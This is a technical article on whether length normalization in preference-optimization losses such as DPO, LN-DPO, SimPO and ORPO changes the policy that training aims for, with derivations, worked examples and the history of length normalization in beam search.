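# Whether length normalization changes what preference optimization learns

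## How does preference optimization use response length?

Preference optimization trains language models on comparisons between answers. Each training example consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label recording which answer a person or another model preferred. Training raises the score of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. The score comes from the probabilities that the model being trained assigns to the answer's text, and it is commonly computed by either adding up the logarithms of those probabilities or averaging them. Averaging divides the sum by the answer's length, which researchers call length normalization.

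Length normalization is usually meant to counter the wordiness that preference training causes. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of the field, describes a systematic growth in response length under the main training methods. Dividing a response's log-probability by its length is a simple remedy, and several published training recipes include it, among them *Tulu 3* (2024), the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) and *Limite 1B* (2026). *Tulu 3* describes the result as "simply the DPO objective" with normalized log-probabilities. DPO (Direct Preference Optimization) is one of the most popular preference-training methods. Its formula, however, comes from a derivation that gives the sum of the token log-probabilities, and normalization replaces that sum with an average.

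### Tokens, policies and preference pairs

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens written so far. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that training usually starts with pretraining on trillions of tokens, which gives the model broad knowledge, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers, which gets it to follow instructions, and then preference training.

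The word "policy" comes from reinforcement learning, where it means a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy π(y|x) is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers y to a prompt x. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its next-token probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

log π(y|x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁), with t running from 1 to |y|

|y| is the length of the answer in tokens. The last token is a special marker that ends the answer, and it counts. Without it, the product would give the probability that an answer begins with these words, which is a different thing from the probability that it consists of them. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) follows the same convention and includes any end-of-turn token whose probability enters the score.

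Suppose an answer has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Its probability is 0.36, its summed log-probability is −1.02 and its average log-probability is −0.34. Adding a token can never raise the sum, because no probability exceeds one. If every token has probability 0.8, the summed log-probability is −2.2 for a 10-token answer and −22.3 for a 100-token answer, while the average is −0.22 for both.

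A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Researchers often use Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogues, in which annotators ranked an assistant's replies, and Reddit TL;DR, in which they judged short summaries of Reddit posts.

### From a reward to the DPO loss

To learn from such pairs one needs a model of how people choose. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. It supposes that each answer has a hidden reward r(x,y), and that the probability of preferring one answer depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

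P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ( r(x,y⁺) − r(x,y⁻) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A difference of 1 gives 73% and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

A second ingredient fixes what a good policy is, given the reward. Choosing the highest-reward answer every time would drag the model far from the text it was fluent in, and into regions where nobody has checked the reward. The KL-regularized objective therefore charges for distance from a frozen reference policy πref, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

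maximize E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ πref), where KL(π ‖ πref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)]

The expectation is over answers drawn from π, the sum in the KL divergence is over all possible answers, and β controls how strongly the objective penalizes drift from the reference model. In classical reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to the pairs and then optimize this objective with reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that removes both steps.

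Their derivation begins with the policy that maximizes the objective. Fix a prompt and treat the probability of each answer as a variable, with the constraint that the probabilities sum to one. *EXACT* (2026) gives the calculation with a Lagrange multiplier λ for that constraint. Setting the derivative for each answer to zero yields

r(x,y) − β · (log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π shows that each answer's probability is its reference probability times exp(r/β), times a factor that is the same for all answers to the prompt. The constraint determines that factor:

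πopt(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ πref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β)

The objective is strictly concave, so no other policy does as well. *DRPO* (2025), a paper on shortening the reasoning of language models, derives the same form differently, by rewriting the objective as a constant minus a multiple of the KL divergence from π to πopt. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best π is πopt.

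The next step turns this equation around. Taking logarithms and rearranging expresses the reward through the policy that is optimal for it:

r(x,y) = β · log[πopt(y|x)/πref(y|x)] + β · log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) is infeasible because it is a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley-Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β · log Z(x) term, so it cancels.

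For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards 0, 1 and 2, and let β = 1. Then Z = 2.793, and the optimal probabilities are 0.179, 0.292 and 0.529. The log-ratio of optimal to reference probability is −0.027 for the second answer and 0.973 for the third. Each is lower than the answer's reward by log Z = 1.027, which cancels when we subtract one from the other, so their difference is exactly 1, the same as the difference in rewards.

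Putting the trainable policy π in the place of πopt, and asking for the policy under which the observed labels are most probable, gives the DPO loss:

−log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)] )

The quantity β · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] is the implicit reward, the score that the loss assigns to an answer through the policy's own probabilities. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that omitting the Z(x) term loses no generality, because two reward functions that differ only by an amount depending on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy. The proof requires this amount to be the same for both answers. A term that depended on an answer's length would not cancel between answers of different lengths.

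### How length enters the score

The implicit reward of DPO contains the probability of the whole answer, so it breaks up into tokens just as the log-probability does. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, write it out in that form:

β · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] = β · Σₜ log[π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)/πref(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)]

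A longer answer adds more terms to the summed log-ratio, so length magnifies whatever change the policy has made, in either direction. If the policy has raised the log-probability of every token by 0.02, the sum is 2 for a 100-token answer and 4 for a 200-token answer. If it has lowered every token's log-probability by 0.02, the sums are −2 and −4, so the longer answer scores lower.

Unlike a plain summed log-probability, DPO's implicit reward does not depend on length at the start of training. The policy and the reference policy are then the same model, so every answer has an implicit reward of zero. In *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with \*PO*, Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore credit DPO with an implicit length normalization through the reference model. But they object that the variance of the log-ratio increases with length, so they divided each log-ratio by the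 length of its answer and called the method LN-DPO.

The case for dividing by length is stronger in SimPO (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), which has no reference policy. A long answer has a much lower summed log-probability than a short one, so when the preferred answer is longer, training would have to inflate the probabilities of long sequences to give it the higher score. Meng and colleagues expected this to degrade the text, so they used the average log-probability instead. They also added a target margin γ, by which the preferred answer's score should exceed the rejected one's.

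The three losses side by side, with the division by length in bold:

DPO: −log σ( β · log[π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)] − β · log[π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)] )

LN-DPO: −log σ( (β**/|y⁺|**) · log[π(y⁺|x)/πref(y⁺|x)] − (β**/|y⁻|**) · log[π(y⁻|x)/πref(y⁻|x)] )

SimPO: −log σ( (β**/|y⁺|**) · log π(y⁺|x) − (β**/|y⁻|**) · log π(y⁻|x) − γ )

DPO and LN-DPO differ only in the bold factor. SimPO shares that factor but also drops πref and subtracts γ. Ahrabian and colleagues point out that LN-DPO is close to SimPO with a margin that varies from pair to pair. Expanding the log-ratios shows that this margin is β times the difference between the average log-probabilities that the reference policy gives to the two answers. SimPO also has no KL penalty, so Meng and colleagues relied on a small learning rate, varied training data and the robustness of large models to keep the policy near its starting point.

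Dividing by length partly acts as a change of scale. If both answers in a pair have 100 tokens, LN-DPO with β = 2 is exactly DPO with β = 0.02. This is why the usual values of β differ so much between the two methods. Ahrabian and colleagues searched between 0.01 and 0.5 for DPO and between 1.0 and 3.5 for LN-DPO, and *Limite 1B* uses β = 5. Changing β cannot undo the whole effect, though, because real data contain answers of different lengths. With β = 2, LN-DPO treats a pair of 20-token answers as DPO would with β = 0.1, and a pair of 400-token answers as DPO would with β = 0.005. Lu and colleagues, who also considered averaging, multiplied the averaged scores by the mean length of the two answers to restore the original scale for each pair.

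When the two answers differ in length, rescaling β does not make LN-DPO equivalent to DPO, and the two methods can rank the pair in opposite ways. Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens with an average log-ratio of 0.02 per token, and the rejected answer has 50 tokens with an average of 0.04. The summed log-ratios are 4 and 2. Under DPO with β = 0.1, the difference in implicit reward is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the policy ranks the pair correctly and the implied probability of the observed preference is 55%. Under LN-DPO with β = 10, the difference is 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2, so the same policy ranks the pair incorrectly and the probability is 45%.

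### Two sources of length bias

Discussions of length bias often run together two things that have different causes.

One source of length bias is the preference labels. Annotators and judges may tend to choose the longer answer, which would put the bias in the data before training starts. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured small gaps in the two datasets described above. Preferred answers average 79.6 tokens in HH, against 75.7 for rejected ones, and 37.9 in TL;DR, against 35.2, so they are about 5% and 8% longer. This kind of bias does not require a particular loss. The separate reward model of classical RLHF gives each answer a single score without summing over tokens, and it can still learn from the labels that longer is better.

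A preference for longer answers may not be an error, since a longer answer may be more complete. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, prove that the labels alone cannot determine whether it is. They model each annotator as adding a personal bonus to answers that have some attribute, such as being much longer than the alternative. Lowering every annotator's bonus by a fixed amount and raising the true reward of the attribute by the same amount leaves the probability of every judgment unchanged. Comparing annotators therefore shows which of them favour length more, but deciding whether the preference they share reflects bias or quality has to rest on something other than the labels.

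The other source is the loss's own dependence on length, which would remain even if annotators were indifferent to length. Lu and colleagues attribute it to the sum over tokens. They say a preferred answer much longer than the rejected one gets an overestimated reward because it has more terms, while a short but sound preferred answer gets an underestimated one. In the example above, the policy has changed the 100-token and 200-token answers by the same amount per token, but the longer one scores twice as high. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) also treats length bias as a structural weakness of DPO-like objectives.

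According to *Limite 1B*, the summed reward gap between answers of different lengths "partly reflects length rather than quality", and dividing by length removes the bias. That holds if the per-token changes are about as large in long answers as in short ones, but the formula alone does not imply this. At the optimum, an answer's summed log-ratio depends only on its reward. If a 50-token answer and a 200-token answer to the same prompt have equal rewards, their summed log-ratios are equal too, so the longer answer's average per token is a quarter as large. The per-token changes may well be similar in the middle of training, when the policy has seen a limited number of pairs and adjusts the same parameters for all of them.

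Published reasons for length normalization do not always distinguish between the two sources. *Tulu 3* justifies dividing by length by citing the length bias common in human and model preferences, which is a property of the labels. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* attributes the growth in length to annotators who favour longer answers, then says SimPO's per-token score addresses it directly. But dividing by length does not change the labels. If annotators chose the longer answer in most pairs, a length-normalized loss still rewards the policy for scoring those answers higher, although the score is now a per-token average. Experiments are needed to determine how trained models behave in that situation.

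DPO derives the summed log-ratio in its loss by inverting the expression for the optimal policy of the KL-regularized objective. Dividing that sum by response length changes the formula that links the labels to the objective. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) objects that, with length normalization, training maximizes an answer's average reward per token instead of its total reward. A division meant to correct the loss's dependence on length may therefore change the policy that training aims for, even when the labels contain no length preference.

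## What does the average log-probability of a response measure?

The average log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of the geometric mean of its token probabilities:

(1/|y|) · log π(y|x) = log g(y|x), where g(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|)

The geometric mean g is the |y|-th root of the product of the token probabilities. For the earlier three-token answer with probability 0.36, g is the cube root, 0.711, and its logarithm is −0.34, the average log-probability. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a language model predicts a text, is 1/g, so the average log-probability is the negative logarithm of the perplexity. The perplexity here is 1.41, which means the model was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 1.41 equally likely tokens.

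*Calibration of Large Language Models on Code Summarization* (2024) compared the arithmetic and geometric means of token probabilities as measures of a model's confidence in its summaries of code. The geometric mean consistently gave better calibration. It is less sensitive to very high token probabilities. If one token has probability 0.99 and the next has 0.01, the arithmetic mean is 0.5 and the geometric mean is about 0.1.

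The average log-probability describes a typical token, not the whole response. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model might reply "Canberra" (probability 0.3) and then stop (0.9). Or it might begin a full sentence with "The" (0.25), followed by seven more tokens with probabilities 0.8, 0.95, 0.98, 0.95, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.95.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability | Summed log-probability | Average log-probability | Geometric mean |
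|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 0.270 | −1.31 | −0.65 | 0.52 |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 8 | 0.155 | −1.87 | −0.23 | 0.79 |

The one-word answer is 1.7 times as likely, but the full sentence has the higher average. Nearly all the uncertainty in the sentence is in its opening, because once the model has written "The capital", the rest is easy to predict. The average spreads the low log-probability of that opening over eight tokens. Predictable padding can raise an average in the same way.

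Predictability per token carries some information about quality. *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* (2025) tested how well several scores separate grammatical from ungrammatical English sentences. The average log-probability, and a variant that also corrects for how common the tokens are, consistently did better than the others, but the area under the curve never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same models were correct about 80% of the time on minimal pairs, where the two sentences differ only in the grammatical feature under test. The two answers in a preference pair usually differ in much more than a single feature.

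### Geometric means do not sum to one

The probabilities of all finite answers to a prompt sum to at most one. They sum to exactly one if the model always stops eventually. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a model built from next-token probabilities can put some of its probability on text that never ends, and then the probabilities of the finite answers sum to less than one.

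The geometric means of the token probabilities, summed over all possible answers, can exceed one. A root of a number between zero and one is larger than the number itself, so the geometric mean for any answer of two or more tokens is larger than the answer's probability. Take a toy model that at each step writes "a", writes "b" or stops, each with probability 1/3. It has 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible answers of length n, counting the end marker. Each has probability (1/3)ⁿ but a geometric mean of 1/3, so the geometric means of the four answers of length three already add up to 4/3.

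| Longest answer admitted | Number of answers | Sum of probabilities | Sum of geometric means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 2 tokens | 3 | 0.556 | 1 |
| 3 tokens | 7 | 0.704 | 2.33 |
| 10 tokens | 1,023 | 0.983 | 341 |
| 20 tokens | 1,048,575 | 0.9997 | 349,525 |

The total also grows without bound in any model whose token probabilities all stay above some positive floor p. With V tokens besides the end marker, there are Vⁿ⁻¹ answers of length n, and each has a geometric mean of at least p, so together they add at least p · Vⁿ⁻¹ to the total. Real models can meet this condition. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes a network that clips raw token scores to between −25 and 25, which guarantees a floor, although a very low one.

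If length is limited, the total is finite, and dividing by it gives a probability distribution. Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues (2024) define a policy from the geometric mean by this kind of division in *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment*. The resulting policy can be very different from the original. With a limit of 20 tokens, the toy example becomes a uniform distribution over 1,048,575 answers, about half of which are 20 tokens long. The original model produces an answer of that length about 0.015% of the time.

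Researchers who use the quantity often acknowledge that it is not a probability. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov, et al., 2026) calls it "no longer a strict probability measure" but says that optimizing it often improves numerical stability and training. *MARS* (2024), a paper on estimating how uncertain a model is about its answers, also acknowledges this and notes that earlier work in that field still used the geometric mean in place of the sequence's probability.

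For SimPO this is not an immediate problem. Its loss only subtracts one score from another, and a score does not have to be a probability. The difficulty arises when a formula needs one. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, proposed a method that combines supervised fine-tuning and preference training in a single stage, without a reference policy. To the ordinary fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer they add a weighted term that compares the odds of the two answers:

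−log σ( log[odds(y⁺|x)/odds(y⁻|x)] ), where odds(y|x) = g(y|x)/(1 − g(y|x))

Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate the answer than not to generate it. That would be right if g were the answer's probability. In the Canberra example, the formula gives odds of 1.08 for the single word and 3.8 for the sentence, which would mean that each answer has a probability above one half. They can't both, because the model gives only one answer at a time. The true odds are 0.37 for the word and 0.18 for the sentence.

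However, using the true probability would make the odds pointless. An answer of 100 tokens with probability 0.8 each has a total probability of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰. One minus that is practically one, so the odds ratio would reduce to a plain ratio of probabilities. With the geometric mean, the term is better understood as the odds of a typical token, meaning how much more likely the model is to write the token in the answer than to write something else in its place. The method works despite the mistaken interpretation. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained with ORPO won 12.2% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, in which a judge model compares answers with those of GPT-4. Gorbatovski and colleagues say that the odds ratio, unlike DPO's log-ratio, does not come from a reinforcement learning objective, and they include it in their comparison because of its empirical success.

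### From beam search to preference losses

Dividing log-probability by length began as a way to choose among finished outputs, with no change to training. Speech recognition and translation systems search for a high-probability output, but there are too many candidates to check them all. Beam search therefore keeps a fixed number of the most probable partial outputs, extends each by one token, and trims the list back to that number. Each added token lowers the summed log-probability, so short outputs have an advantage.

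Graves (2012), in *Sequence Transduction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, dealt with this by returning the output with the highest log-probability per token. His network recognized phonemes in recorded speech, and he cited similar techniques in older systems for speech and handwriting. *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) credits a 2014 translation system with introducing division by length, though Graves had used it in 2012. It also describes this as the most widely used correction in translation, because it has no parameter to tune. *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* (2017), a tutorial, calls the method heuristic and describes a more probabilistic alternative, which multiplies the translation's probability by the probability of its length given the length of the source sentence.

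Google's researchers began with the plain average, then found it better to divide by |y|^α, with α usually between 0.6 and 0.7. They finally divided by (5 + |y|)^α/(5 + 1)^α and added a penalty for leaving parts of the source sentence untranslated. With both corrections, their default was α = 0.2. Going from a 20-token to a 40-token translation then increases the divisor by only 12%, whereas a plain average would double it. On English–French, the combination raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, from 30.3 to 31.4. The corrections helped less after the researchers refined the model with reinforcement learning on a translation score. The researchers suggest that this training had already taught the model to cover the whole source sentence.

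Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, explain why short outputs outscore longer ones. A model that generates one word at a time assigns some probability to stopping immediately, and any other translation must keep its total probability above that to outscore the empty one. In one of their examples, the empty translation has a log-probability of −10.1, and the correct translation falls below that by its third token. A narrow beam hides the problem by discarding the empty translation early. When they widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 candidates for Russian–English, BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7 and 37.3% of the outputs were empty. With length normalization, the wide beam had a BLEU score of 25.3.

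Murray and Chiang nevertheless found it "strange" to change the model's score without changing how the model is trained. They argue that, in principle, one should train the corrected score directly, by dividing the exponential of the correct translation's score by the sum of such exponentials over all translations. They considered that this required too much computation. With length normalization, each exponential is the geometric mean of a translation's token probabilities, and the sum of these means is infinite without a length limit. SimPO trains on the average log-probability but avoids the sum by comparing only two answers at a time.

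In *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) replaced beam search with an exact search that finds a translation model's most probable output. Adding a token always lowers a translation's probability, so the search could abandon any partial translation that was less probable than the best complete one found so far. On 2,169 English–German sentences, the empty translation was the most probable output 51.8% of the time. Exact search scored 2.1 BLEU, compared with 30.3 for beam search with a beam of 10. With a stronger model, the empty translation was still the most probable output for 25.8% of the sentences.

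They then used exact search to find the translation with the highest average log-probability for each sentence in about half the test set. This raised BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4 and lengthened translations from 74% to 103% of the reference length. Beam search without any correction scored slightly higher, at 37.0. Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that length normalization steers the search toward translations of about the right length but doesn't fix the model, and they saw no probabilistic justification for it.

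Multiple-choice tests have a similar problem when the options differ in length, and averaging is a common remedy there too. *LUMOS* (2026) scores candidate answers with the geometric mean to reduce bias toward shorter or longer ones. As in translation, the task is to rank a set of finished texts.

Researchers began using the average log-probability in preference training with little discussion. RRHF (2023) applies a ranking loss to the average log-probabilities of answers. According to Grinsztajn and colleagues, the RRHF paper neither gives a reason for averaging nor tests the alternative. They also found that Hugging Face's widely used training library averages log-probabilities in its code for IPO, a variant of DPO with a squared loss. The original IPO paper did not discuss averaging, and its experiments covered only bandits, which are simple decision problems. ORPO, SimPO and LN-DPO also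 used the average in 2024.

Grinsztajn and colleagues give their own reason, that supervised fine-tuning already averages its loss over tokens. But that loss is linear in the log-probability, so dividing by length only changes a single answer's weight in the loss. In DPO, dividing by length can reverse the order of the two answers, as in the earlier example with 200 and 50 tokens.

### Does the average match how models generate text?

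To justify SimPO, Meng and colleagues argue more specifically that DPO's implicit reward does not match "the metric used to guide generation", which they describe as approximately the average log-probability under the policy. Training on the average would remove this mismatch. They cite beam search and multiple-choice tasks as precedents for using the average.

The argument is sound for beam search with length normalization, because the average decides which finished output the system returns. It is weaker for a partial correction such as Google's, which at α = 0.2 is much closer to a sum than to an average. The average also plays a limited part in the search itself. Graves's algorithm uses summed log-probabilities to choose which partial outputs to keep, and divides by length only at the end.

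Chatbots usually generate text by sampling, which does not rank whole answers. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) describes generating one token at a time until the end marker appears, and treats the search for a high-probability sequence separately. When sampling, the model draws each token according to its probability given the text so far, so the summed log-probability alone determines the chance of a particular answer. In 1,000 draws from the Canberra example, about 270 would be the single word and 155 the full sentence, although the sentence has the higher average log-probability. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step, does not compare whole answers either.

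To produce training data for some of their models, Meng and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt at a temperature of 0.8, which makes likely tokens somewhat more likely to be drawn. They then used a separate reward model to pick the best and worst of the five. They did not use the average log-probability to generate the answers or to choose among them.

Sampling also lacks the problem that led translation researchers to divide by length. That problem is serious only when a search procedure looks for the most probable output, because an empty output can be the most probable single output and still be very rare. If Murray and Chiang's figure of −10.1 is a natural logarithm, sampling from their model would produce the empty translation about once in 24,000 attempts.

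The argument still supports removing πref from the score, but not dividing by length. Generation uses the policy alone, while DPO's implicit reward also depends on the reference policy, so the model may be less likely to generate an answer with a higher implicit reward. Meng and colleagues' other reason for averaging is the risk of inflated probabilities for long answers, which concerns the loss and does not depend on how the model generates text.

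## Which policy does a length-normalized loss aim for?

Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss from an objective, so the policy that minimizes the loss on ideal data also maximizes the objective. LN-DPO instead adds the division by length directly to the loss, without deriving it from an objective, so finding the policy it leads to requires solving for the minimum of the changed loss.

The solution needs three assumptions. The labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with some reward r. Annotators compare every pair of answers to a prompt often enough to reveal the true preference probabilities (full coverage). Answers have a maximum length, which keeps their number finite.

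### The optimum of LN-DPO

Suppose annotators prefer answer y to answer y′ with probability p, and the policy implies a probability q. The expected loss on this pair is −p · log q − (1 − p) · log(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the two probabilities agree when the difference in implicit reward equals the difference in true reward:

(β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] − (β/|y′|) · log[π(y′|x)/πref(y′|x)] = r(x,y) − r(x,y′)

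If this holds for every pair, the implicit reward can differ from r only by an amount c(x) that is the same for all answers to the prompt:

(β/|y|) · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)] = r(x,y) − c(x)

Multiplying by |y|/β and taking exponentials gives the policy:

π(y|x) = πref(y|x) · exp( |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x)) / β )

The probabilities must sum to one, which determines c(x). Raising c lowers every term of the sum, so only one value satisfies this requirement. If c were the lowest reward of any answer, no probability would fall below its reference value, and the sum would be at least one. If c were the highest reward, the sum would be at most one. Therefore, c(x) lies between the lowest and highest rewards. Answers with a reward above c(x) become more likely than under the reference policy, and answers with a reward below it become less likely.

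DPO's optimum has a similar form, πref(y|x) · exp((r(x,y) − β · log Z(x))/β), but with its own threshold β · log Z(x) and without the factor |y|. For a given prompt, DPO changes an answer's log-probability by an amount that depends only on its reward. LN-DPO's change also depends on length, as if each token added the answer's full reward minus c(x). If two answers have the same reward and it is above c(x), an answer of 200 tokens gets twice the increase in log-probability that an answer of 100 tokens gets. If the reward is below c(x), the longer answer gets twice the decrease.

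If all answers are equally good, c(x) equals their common reward and the optimum is the reference policy itself, so length has no effect without a difference in reward. A more informative lower bound on the threshold c(x) is the reference policy's average reward with each answer weighted by its length. This bound holds because exp(z) is never less than 1 + z, so the sum can equal one only if the average of |y| · (r − c) under the reference policy is zero or negative. When β is very large, c(x) is close to this bound, and as β shrinks, c(x) rises toward the highest reward. When β is small, most answers therefore fall below the threshold, and extra length lowers their probability.

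This policy is still the optimum of a KL-regularized objective. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) proves that any policy π is optimal for the reward β · log[π(y|x)/πref(y|x)]. For a competing policy q, the expected reward minus the penalty is

E[β · log(π/πref)] − β · KL(q ‖ πref) = −β · KL(q ‖ π), with answers drawn from q

The right-hand side is never positive, and it is zero only when q = π. At the optimum of LN-DPO, β · log(π/πref) equals |y| · (r − c). LN-DPO therefore leads to the policy that is best for the reward |y| · (r(x,y) − c(x)), whereas DPO leads to the policy that is best for r(x,y), the reward behind the labels. The proof covers every policy, so having such an objective does not in itself make a policy good; that depends on the reward in the objective. The same paper also cautions that this reward changes with the policy during training,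 so the identity describes the end point and does not mean that training maximizes a fixed reward.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, each with a reference probability of 0.25. Two have 10 tokens and two have 100. At each length, one answer is good (reward 1) and the other is bad (reward 0). The average length is 55 tokens, so LN-DPO's β is 55 times DPO's to make the methods comparable.

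| Answer | Tokens | Reward | DPO, β = 1 | LN-DPO, β = 55 | DPO, β = 0.1 | LN-DPO, β = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short good | 10 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.265 | 0.500 | 0.276 |
| Long good | 100 | 1 | 0.366 | 0.443 | 0.500 | 0.679 |
| Short bad | 10 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.00002 | 0.045 |
| Long bad | 100 | 0 | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.00002 | 0.00000001 |

The threshold is c ≈ 0.686 for β = 55 and c ≈ 0.945 for β = 5.5. For the long good answer under β = 55, the formula gives 0.25 · exp(100 · 0.314/55) = 0.443.

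All four policies reproduce the labels exactly. Annotators prefer a good answer to a bad one 73% of the time, which in the Bradley-Terry model requires a difference of 1 in implicit reward. Under LN-DPO with β = 55, the long good answer has a summed log-ratio of 0.571, so its implicit reward is 0.571 · 55/100 = 0.314. The short bad answer has a summed log-ratio of −0.125 and an implicit reward of −0.125 · 55/10 = −0.686, which is lower by 1. Because both methods predict the labels equally well at their optimum, testing how well they rank pairs by implicit reward would not distinguish them, but the policies differ when they generate text.

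DPO treats the two good answers alike and the two bad answers alike, while LN-DPO favours the longer good answer and the shorter bad one. With β = 55, these effects nearly balance, and the average length of a sampled answer rises only from 55 to 56 tokens. With β = 5.5, it rises to 71, because the bad answers have too little probability left to offset the shift among the good ones. As β approaches zero, DPO would split the probability equally between the two good answers, while LN-DPO would give 0.28 to the short one and 0.72 to the long one.

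LN-DPO also suppresses the short bad answer too little, because its effective KL penalty, β divided by length, is ten times as strong for a 10-token answer as for a 100-token one. With β = 5.5, LN-DPO leaves the short bad answer with a probability of 4.5%, compared with 0.002% under DPO with β = 0.1.

LN-DPO's policy does worse than DPO's on both terms of DPO's own objective with β = 1. Its expected reward is 0.707, compared with 0.731 for DPO's policy, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.151, compared with 0.111. This makes it the worse policy if r is the quantity to maximize and the KL divergence over whole answers is the right measure of drift. Someone who rejects either premise could still prefer LN-DPO's target, but would have to justify the reward |y| · (r − c).

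The equal reference probabilities are artificial, since any particular 100-token answer is normally far less likely than a 10-token one. But the probabilities of all answers with the same length and reward change by the same factor, so each row can represent a whole class of answers. The example also assumes that reward and length are unrelated. If annotators reward length itself, that preference is part of r and therefore of LN-DPO's target.

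### When the data cover only one pair per prompt

Preference datasets often have only one pair of answers per prompt, which is very far from full coverage. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* that the normalizing constant cancels in both the DPO and SimPO losses, so neither loss contains any information about it. The model's next-token probabilities always sum to one, but a pair of answers does not determine how much probability all the other answers should get.

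In DPO, the missing constant multiplies the probabilities of both answers by the same factor, so the loss still determines the ratio between them. In LN-DPO, the constant's effect on an answer's log-probability is proportional to the answer's length, so changing the constant shifts the longer answer's log-probability more and changes the ratio.

Suppose annotators compare only the long good answer and the short bad one from the example, still preferring the good answer 73% of the time. Each row below gives a policy that minimizes the LN-DPO loss with β = 55:

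| c | Long good (preferred) | Short bad (rejected) | All other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.621 | 0.228 | 0.151 |
| 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.488 |
| 1.2 | 0.174 | 0.201 | 0.625 |

In the last row, the policy is more likely to write the rejected answer than the preferred one, yet its loss on this pair is the same as in the other rows. DPO with β = 1 would also allow the two probabilities to rise or fall together, but the preferred answer would always be 2.72 times as likely as the rejected one. With one pair per prompt, the value of c that training reaches depends on the starting model, the optimizer and what the model learns from other prompts, so the loss alone does not guarantee the optimum derived above.

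### Deriving the average from three operations

Grinsztajn and colleagues offer what they call a principled derivation of length normalization. They arrive at the average through three operations on policies:

1. The operation F replaces each answer's probability by the geometric mean of its token probabilities and divides by the total, Fπ(y|x) = π(y|x)^(1/|y|) / Z₁(x).
2. The operation T takes a policy and returns the KL-regularized optimum around it, which multiplies each probability by exp(r(x,y)/β) and divides by the new total.
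3. The inverse F⁻¹ converts the result back to an ordinary policy.

They define the length-normalized solution as F⁻¹TF applied to πref. In their interpretation, the optimization step T ignores length because it works on geometric means, and F⁻¹ then makes the final policy take length into account.

They state that F is a bijection, meaning that every policy comes from exactly one policy, which is correct when the number of answers is finite. They also state that the inverse is proportional to π(y|x)^|y|, which is incorrect if "proportional" has its usual meaning of a single constant for all answers to a prompt. Suppose one answer has one token and probability 0.75, and the other has two tokens and probability 0.25. The geometric means of their token probabilities are 0.75 and 0.5, which add up to 1.25, so F gives 0.6 and 0.4. Raising these to the powers 1 and 2 gives 0.6 and 0.16, and dividing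 by their sum gives 0.79 and 0.21, not the original 0.75 and 0.25.

To undo F, one has to reverse the division by Z₁ before raising to the power |y|:

π(y|x) = (Z₁(x) · Fπ(y|x))^|y|

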